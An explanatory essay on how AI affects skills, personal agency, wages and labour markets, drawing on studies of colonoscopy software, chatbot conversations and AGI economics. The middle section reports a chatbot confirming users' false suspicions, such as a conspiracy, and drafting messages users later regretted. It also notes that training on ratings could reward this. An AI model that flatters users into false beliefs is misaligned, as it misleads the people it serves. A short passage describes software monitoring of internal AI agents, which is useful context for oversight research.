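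These doctors seem to have become worse at working alone within a few months of getting help. But the study didn't randomly assign them to use the software, and it had no comparable group that went without it. The decline may have come from differences between patients in the two periods, the season, or some other change at the centres. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have been paying less attention because they had grown used to the software's help, which would be easier to fix than a loss of skill.

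In a Norwegian trial, researchers followed doctors for longer and then took the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recorded 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors, seven of whom had done 1,000 or fewer colonoscopies. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

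| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed at any stage. The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases.

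The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed is 0.76 to 1.12 times the original odds, which would put the true rate between about 23% and 31%. A drop as steep as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in Norway, but a drop of five percentage points is possible.

The result for the less experienced doctors is hard to interpret because their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors early in their careers normally improve over such a period. Without a similar group who never used the software, nobody can tell whether it held back their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Bainbridge worried most about people who learn a job after the machine is introduced, and neither study settles whether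 that worry is justified.

Go professionals may have improved because they see a program's evaluation only after choosing a move. The colonoscopy software marks possible polyps while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor gets less practice at finding them first. If timing is the reason, hospitals could protect doctors' skill by switching the software off for some procedures, or by showing its marks only after the doctor has finished looking.

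### Who makes the decision?

A person can have skill without control, or control without skill. For example, a government minister may decide what a law should do without being able to draft it, and a highly skilled clerk may make no decisions. Being in charge requires agency, which means forming one's own aims, judging what would serve them and acting on that judgement.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of people losing agency to a chatbot. Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, gave them access to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read users' messages. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or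 their actions don't fit their values.

A transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, rating it from none to severe in each of the three respects. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed that a government conspiracy was following the user. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements, or decisions and actions that depended on their values, were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

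When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. This may be partly because a coding mistake tends to crash the program, whereas someone can be wrong about a partner's motives for years without being corrected.

The chatbot rarely pressed an invented falsehood on an unwilling user. More often, the user proposed a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on that agreement. In other conversations, people asked what to say to a partner or relative, received a complete message and appeared to send it unchanged. Some returned to say they regretted sending the message and that the words had not been theirs.

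Signs of actual harm were less common. About 0.048% of conversations showed users adopting a false belief and acting on it, and 0.018% showed them taking actions they seemed to regret. These are probably underestimates, because they count only people who revealed the outcome in the same conversation. The classifications are also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

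Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which a user had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only where people had acted against their own values or judgement, and many of those people had noticed that they had. Training on such ratings could encourage disempowering replies, just as it could encourage flattery. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

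The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be due to changes in the models, in who leaves ratings, or in how willing those people are to confide in a chatbot. The data cannot separate these explanations.

### Otto's notebook

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks much of the worry about relying on machines comes from a mistaken view of the mind. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include things outside the body. People have done long division on paper and kept appointments in diaries for centuries, and few would say they lost their agency by doing so.

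Clark and David Chalmers set out the underlying theory, the extended mind, in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. On this view, relying on the notebook does not harm Otto's agency, though taking it away would.

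This is a good reply to anyone who treats all dependence as loss. Sharma and colleagues accept the point themselves, and do not count a navigator who has satellite positioning as disempowered for forgetting how to steer by the stars. Using AI can also sharpen thinking. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, an article on gifted students, points out that an AI's answer may lead a student to question an assumption or ask something new.

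Clark and Chalmers required that Otto always have his notebook with him, consult it easily and trust it without checking. They added, with less confidence, that he must have consciously endorsed its contents earlier. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, and the company behind it can change how it answers overnight. Trusting a chatbot without checking would make it more like a part of the mind by Clark and Chalmers's criteria, but would also leave the user most exposed to its mistakes.

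*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes the category of "midtended" cognition, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. Suppose someone begins a letter of apology and accepts the AI's suggestion for the second half. The writer approved every word of that half but might never have formed the thought it expresses. Approving text afterward is weaker evidence of agency than writing it, especially when the person is tired or the suggestion is flattering.

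Whether a habit of relying on a machine is healthy depends a good deal on what would happen if the machine were wrong. A driver whose satellite navigation leads to the wrong town will notice on arrival. But a chatbot asked whether someone should leave a marriage has heard only one side, and the person may never find out that its advice was bad. Reliance is safer where people can recognise a bad answer and would reject it. The fake hotel reviews show that having the final say doesn't give people that ability.

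It also matters whether people can give their own reasons for a decision. "I left because we want different lives" is a person's own reason, even if a chatbot helped them reach it, but "Claude told me he was toxic" is not. It matters too whether they could stop using the chatbot or turn to another source. Needing a tool, such as glasses, is nothing to be ashamed of, but people who can't do without one company's chatbot have given that company power over them.

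Researchers could test all this by following people over time, which would give them evidence they can't get from single conversations. They could ask users weeks later whether they still stand by decisions they made with a chatbot, and compare their answers with those of people who decided without one. They could also take the chatbot away for a while, as the Norwegian trial did with its software.

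The same applies to organisations that supervise machines. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. According to Mint, software screened every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 to people. Those people have the authority to stop an agent, but software chooses nearly everything they see, so their control depends on whether it selects the transcripts that matter.

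## Could human labour lose its economic value?

People who supervise AI agents earn a wage because no machine yet does that part of the job as well for less. AGI, by definition, could do it, along with all other economically valuable work. Whether anyone would still pay people would then depend on how scarce labour is compared with land, machines and other inputs. In a competitive market, a wage equals the worker's marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more hour of work. The more abundant labour is relative to other inputs, the less that hour adds.

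Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, and population grew until an extra person produced only enough to survive on. Factories then multiplied much faster than people, so labour became scarce and wages rose far above subsistence. AGI would make workers easy to multiply too. Korinek models output in that age as *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines that can do anything a person can. Because *L* and *M* enter only as a sum, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the equivalent machine costs.

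### Work done by people or by compute

In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what people would earn in such an economy. He treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and *α* is the compute needed to replicate one person's labour. If *α* is 20, then 20 units of compute replace one person. If no computer can do the work, *α* is infinite.

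Restrepo assumes that, with AGI, computers can do every kind of work using a finite amount of compute, *α*, though that amount may be absurdly large. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of the compute.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand or become boundlessly expensive if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity without holding growth back. He suggests the arts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

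Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose they produced energy and left food to people. Energy would grow with compute while the food supply stayed the same, so an extra meal would become more valuable and an extra kilowatt-hour less valuable. Eventually a firm would earn more by moving some compute into food. That incentive need not arise for supplementary work, so some of it may still be done only by people.

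In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace people everywhere. They argue that sport, for example, is valuable because humans struggle and win. Restrepo answers this kind of objection by arguing that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never tires and is available at any hour.

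Thompson and colleagues concede that growth doesn't require computers to do everything, only enough for output to keep rising. Their objection is stronger when applied to wages. If people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on watching human athletes, athletes' pay would rise with the economy, and computers couldn't undercut it.

### Paid for the compute they save

Once computers do all the bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that output approaches

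*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)) + *N*.

*Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU(*s*), the compute equivalent of one such person, is the compute needed to replicate them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. *N* is the contribution of people whose most compute-intensive work is supplementary and not worth automating. Before AGI, more computers can make each worker more productive, whereas this equation just adds the contributions of people and compute together.

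A made-up economy of 100 people shows the difference. It has two kinds of work, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so both are bottlenecks. A person can do one unit of either kind. A unit of the first kind takes one unit of compute, and a unit of the second takes four.

| Stage | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computers | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 units of compute, first kind of work only | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
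| 10,000 units of compute, both kinds | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 units of compute, both kinds | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, and computers can do only the first. People are then scarce relative to computers, and each earns 5 units of output. Once computers can do the second kind too, adding one person frees four units of compute for other work. Each unit of compute produces 0.25 units of output, so the person earns 1. A hundred times as much compute would then raise output almost a hundredfold, but each person would still earn 1. The labour share, which is the fraction of income paid for human work, tends to zero as compute grows because output keeps rising while total pay does not.

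The same ceiling applies to wages in supplementary work, because employers would buy compute if it cost less than the workers it could replace. Restrepo's title refers to how little these workers would add to output. He writes that the economy would collapse if half the workforce quit today, whereas in the last row of the table, the same loss would reduce output by 0.02%.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He imagines that some of them leave for a "no-AGI zone", where they would produce as people did before and make as much as they used to earn. In a competitive economy no such rearrangement can raise total output, so they must earn at least that much by staying.

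The proof holds under its assumptions, but it compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In the table, AGI doubles the wage from 0.5 to 1 relative to that economy, but cuts it by four fifths relative to the partly automated economy in the second row, which is more like today's. Thompson and colleagues make this objection, and add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The proof also concerns total wages, so some workers' wages could fall even if the total rose.

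Another part of Restrepo's paper is more encouraging than his summary of it. When he assumes that AGI also does scientific research, better production methods raise the value of everything compute can do. A worker's pay equals the value of the compute their work saves, so wages rise with technology. Output grows even faster because compute also keeps growing, so the labour share still tends to zero.

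### Matching eight billion brains

How soon the labour share would shrink depends on how machine compute compares with human compute. In Restrepo's model, the labour share cannot exceed human compute as a fraction of all human and machine compute. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. To match them, machine compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold, or double 16 to 23 times. At that point the labour share could still be as high as one half. After another hundredfold growth in machine compute, it could be no more than about 1%.

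This calculation assumes that replicating a worker takes as much compute as a brain performs. The model doesn't require that, and the amount needed probably varies enormously between tasks. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. Other work, such as that of Restrepo's tireless therapist, might need far more compute than a brain uses. If AI could do the average job with a thousandth of a brain's operations, machines would need ten fewer doublings to catch up. The calculation also counts every child and pensioner as a worker, but leaving out half the population would reduce the number of doublings by only one.

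The figure for machines is out of date. Restrepo took it from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which gives 3.98 × 10²¹ operations a second, probably at peak performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and that 12 to 16 million of these were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures each chip by its peak rate of 8-bit operations, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, 16 million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²² operations a second, some thirty times Restrepo's figure. From that level, matching human compute would take 11 to 18 doublings.

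Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, it would match human compute between about 2034 and 2039.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that such growth can last. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. So far companies have compensated by spending more. Epoch AI expects spending on AI infrastructure to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, and thinks the leading developers can't keep up their recent growth for long unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. If yearly spending stayed at its 2025 level and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, their historical rate, catching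 up would take more than 25 years even on the lower estimate for the brain.

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the compute needed to replace a worker would cost. According to media reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That comes to roughly $2 per chip per hour. At that price, running as many operations as a brain does would cost between $10 and $1,000 an hour, and an employer would pay no more than that to a person it could replace. But compute is getting cheaper, and in Restrepo's model its value settles at *A* only in the long run. Whether people could live on their wages depends on how low that long-run value is.

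### The comparative-advantage argument

A common reply is that people will always have paid work, however capable machines become. The argument goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. Each lesson the AI teaches means five fewer reports, whereas a person who teaches a lesson gives up only one. If the person trades each lesson for three reports, both sides gain. The person has a comparative advantage in teaching, even though the AI is better at both tasks, so people might specialise in teaching and leave the reports to AI.

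Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory implies less than this. With two countries and two goods, it predicts only that at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger than the other, the large one makes both goods. If AI systems multiplied and wrote only reports, there would soon be too many reports and too few lessons, so some of the systems would switch to teaching. After that, nobody would give more than five reports for a lesson, because an AI could always supply one at that rate.

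The person now earns five reports an hour, the best rate that trade with the AI could offer. Each lesson saves the AI three minutes, and five reports is what that time is worth. Adding more AI systems doesn't raise this rate.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. As Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), it implies only that people do better by trading than by not trading. Anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work often no longer paid for their feed.

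### When a machine costs less than a meal

Restrepo shows that wages stay above zero, which is a long way from showing that people could live on them. The result also depends on constant returns to scale, which means that doubling labour and compute doubles output. Land can break that rule. Barnett, who wrote his essay for Epoch AI, uses a standard production function,

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

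where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* includes AGI workers as well as people, *K* is capital and *W* is land, which nobody can make more of. If *L* and *K* both grow *n*-fold, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. More workers and machines share the same land, so each adds less.

Something similar kept most people poor before the industrial age, but starvation limited how far wages could fall. When wages fell below subsistence, people died or had fewer children, and labour became scarcer again. AGI workers would remove that limit if they cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Their numbers could keep growing after wages had fallen too low to keep a human alive, and landowners might earn more by filling farmland with computers than by growing food.

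Restrepo accepts part of this. People in his no-AGI zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, so his reply is more reassuring for landowners than for workers who own no land.

How far wages fall depends heavily on land's share of output, *c*. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital halves the wage. A tenfold fall would take a ten-billion-fold increase, and better technology could offset the fall. Barnett expects technology to keep offsetting it for a time, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the next few decades, he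 worries more about ordinary capital, because chip factories can produce new AGI workers much faster than anyone can double a railway network.

Energy use gives a rough idea of how close machines are to undercutting people. A person runs on about 100 watts of food. Crops turn roughly 1% of the sunlight that reaches them into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so the field that feeds one person could instead supply about 2,000 watts to computers. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, performing as many operations as a brain would take between 5,600 and 560,000 watts.

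A full-time worker works about a quarter of the hours in a week, while a computer can run through all of them. Averaged over the worker's hours alone, the field could supply about 8,400 watts. On the lower estimate for the brain, the computer already needs less land than the person, but on the higher one it needs almost 70 times as much. For now, chips are the main cost, and at $10 an hour or more they are expensive enough that a person could compete with the computer and still earn a living wage.

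In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell suggests that many people who expect full automation to lower wages have assumed decreasing returns to scale without noticing. Natural resources earn only a small share of income today, so he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation unless the economy changes a great deal. With constant returns, wages need not fall even if machines can do everything.

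Wages could rise a good deal, even as labour's share of output shrank, if people and machines remained even slightly complementary. In one of Trammell's examples, output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and technology is held fixed. Machines can produce everything alone, but they still make people more productive. With *L* equal to 1, increasing capital from 100 to 10,000 raises the wage from 11 to 101, while the labour share falls from 9% to 1%.

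Trammell also shows that wages can fall even when land isn't scarce. Workers need tools, and the capital invested in tools could go into robots that work alone. If robots improve faster than tools, investors will move their money into robots. Suppose capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people. If robots that work alone become four times as productive, the wage halves. Such a shift would also undermine Restrepo's no-AGI zone if its farmers needed tractors, because the farmers would have to offer investors the return they could get from robots.

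A comment under the post, apparently from Barnett, says that the two agree on almost all the conditions for falling wages. They differ over how likely those conditions are. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't derive these odds from a model, but he does allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer human service.

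Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that living standards will rise steeply even as wages collapse, because people will have income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in predicting that living standards will rise. Whether they do depends on who owns the machines and whether governments tax them.

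### Wages that rise before they collapse

Rising wages today would not rule out a later collapse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Each newly automated task raises output and wages because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later.

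Labour can stop being scarce well before machines can do everything. Suppose the economy has ten units of capital for each worker, and one unit of capital does as much of any automated task as one worker. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or 91%, there is as much capital for each of those tasks as there is labour for each remaining task. Workers are then no scarcer than machines, so a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, even though 9% of tasks still need a person. Korinek and Suh calculate that if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, wages in such an economy rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

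Saving can delay or prevent a fall in the value of human labour, because it funds new machines that make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate the opposing effects of automation and saving in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
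| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast machines take over the others. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. At more than 18% a year, saving can't keep up with automation, and wages stagnate at a low level. Scarce resources also hold wages down. When a tenth of output is reserved for a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

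The timing and direction of these changes are more informative than the size of the collapse. With the simulation's parameters, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5. Trammell argues that economists have no good way to predict where wages would settle, because the answer depends on which features of today's economy they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. He reports that Korinek agreed the paper's choice had no particular justification. The simulations also hold technology fixed, whereas AI that did research could raise wages along with everything else.

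How abruptly wages fall may depend on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if compute is the constraint, firms automate gradually and each group's wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can cut a group's wages at once, while people whose work cannot yet be automated may temporarily earn large premiums.

Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and think the process may be slow because much technically possible automation would cost more than it saves. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that for tasks the software could already do, hiring people would often remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

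In the near term, automation may change which workers are scarce without making labour as a whole abundant. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have.

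## What do labour markets show so far?

Wages could rise for years before collapsing, so a healthy job market today would not settle the dispute about the long run. Both sides therefore appeal to history. Machines first replaced most farm workers, and people found other work. Machines later replaced most working horses, whose numbers then fell sharply.

### Farmers and horses

The share of American workers who farmed fell from about 41% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, while total employment rose from about 27 million to 137 million. Cheaper food left families with more money for other things, and factories, shops, hospitals and offices hired people to supply them. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimate that about six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

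Optimists expect AI to have the same effect. But people who left the land could move into work that no machine could do, such as keeping accounts or nursing the sick, whereas AGI could do the new jobs too. The history of farming is good evidence that a growing economy keeps creating work, but much weaker evidence that people will do it.

Machines increased demand for horses at first. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million, partly because goods still had to be carted to and from stations. The number peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s, then fell to about 3 million by 1960 as lorries and tractors took over carting and ploughing too. In a 1983 paper, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor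 of production in the same way.

The comparison between human workers and horses holds for the price of work. A horse's labour was worth no more than the cost of getting the same work from an engine, and Restrepo's model sets human wages after AGI in the same way. The comparison also holds for timing, since in 1900 sixty years of figures suggested that engines would not replace horses.

The comparison with horses fails once work no longer provides a living. A horse that no longer earned its feed had no other income, but people own houses, pensions and shares, and those who own enough can live on what machines earn. People can also vote to tax the machines' owners, retrain, or choose as customers to pay for human service. But retraining helps only while people can still do some work for less than machines, and customers need an income to pay for human service. Property and votes matter more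 because neither requires anyone to want a person's labour, though many people own very little.

### The labour share

For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a steady labour share as close to a law. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labour share as the portion of business output paid to workers, including an estimate for the self-employed. In the US, it stayed between roughly 60% and 66% from 1947 to 2000, fell to about 57% by the early 2010s, and was about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began.

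Most of that fall happened before companies had much AI to use, so AI can't explain it. Economists have blamed foreign competition, earlier automation, the growing power of a few large firms, and the way statisticians divide the income of the self-employed between pay and profit. The latest drop is harder to interpret. The AI boom could be lowering labour's measured share without displacing any workers, because output includes the cost of replacing worn-out or outdated equipment, and AI chips go out of date quickly.

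A long decline can also reverse. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages then began to catch up, although a worker in 1840 could reasonably have concluded that machines would never benefit him.

### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they used AI, according to Employ America, a policy research group. The question then covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Bureau widened it in November 2025 to include any business function, so earlier and later figures are not comparable.

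On the wider question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly more than businesses had expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months.

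Most businesses are tiny, so the figure understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the latest six surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Workers also use AI on their own initiative. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025.

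Firms can use AI without depending on it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

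Small firms gave similar answers more recently. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 84% of those using AI had not changed their workforce because of it, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. These owners are not typical of American business, but even among such keen adopters, cutting jobs was only slightly more common than adding them.

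### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up.

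They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

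Firms reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing more. This removed about 6% of the age group's total employment, while base pay hardly changed. Because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the loss is under 0.6% of all jobs in the sample and is barely visible in national totals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from the rest in many ways, and the estimate depends on which differences the researchers adjust for. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has recorded since 2018.

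| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| Both of these and interest rates | −8.0 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of roughly −19 to +3, so it could be due to chance. AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why graduates' jobs are exposed, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, the adjustment is correct.

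ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure is compatible with no gap. Government employment records do show a decline. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries, compared state by state, over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It also found that the drop in hiring began immediately, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to AI alone, because hardly any firms said they were using AI even ten months later.

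### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that the pandemic's shift to working from home had already made beginners less attractive to hire for white-collar jobs. A junior employee at home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, so the employer waits longer for them to become experienced.

The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, and the correlation between the two rankings of occupations is 0.77. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate models, being two standard deviations more exposed to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of an occupation's new hires by 2025. When one model included both, the effect of remote work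 remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that had not.

Other work supports the same conclusion. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, which Temple University (2026) summarises, found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler themselves date the break to late 2022, so the timing is less decisive than he suggests.

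Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. The two teams define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by job title and career history, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The most useful occupations for separating the effects of AI from those of remote work are those with high AI exposure and little remote work, such as bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. In jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment has also grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher. Remote work cannot easily account for that, although older software was already shrinking clerical work. Remote work also doesn't explain why the losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do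 tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. It probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, but the evidence that AI played no part is not strong. Lambert and Schindler themselves say that their results do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

### The graduates of 2026

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, the class of 2026 should have struggled to find jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs of this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of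 the year and a comparison with the spring would have been misleading.

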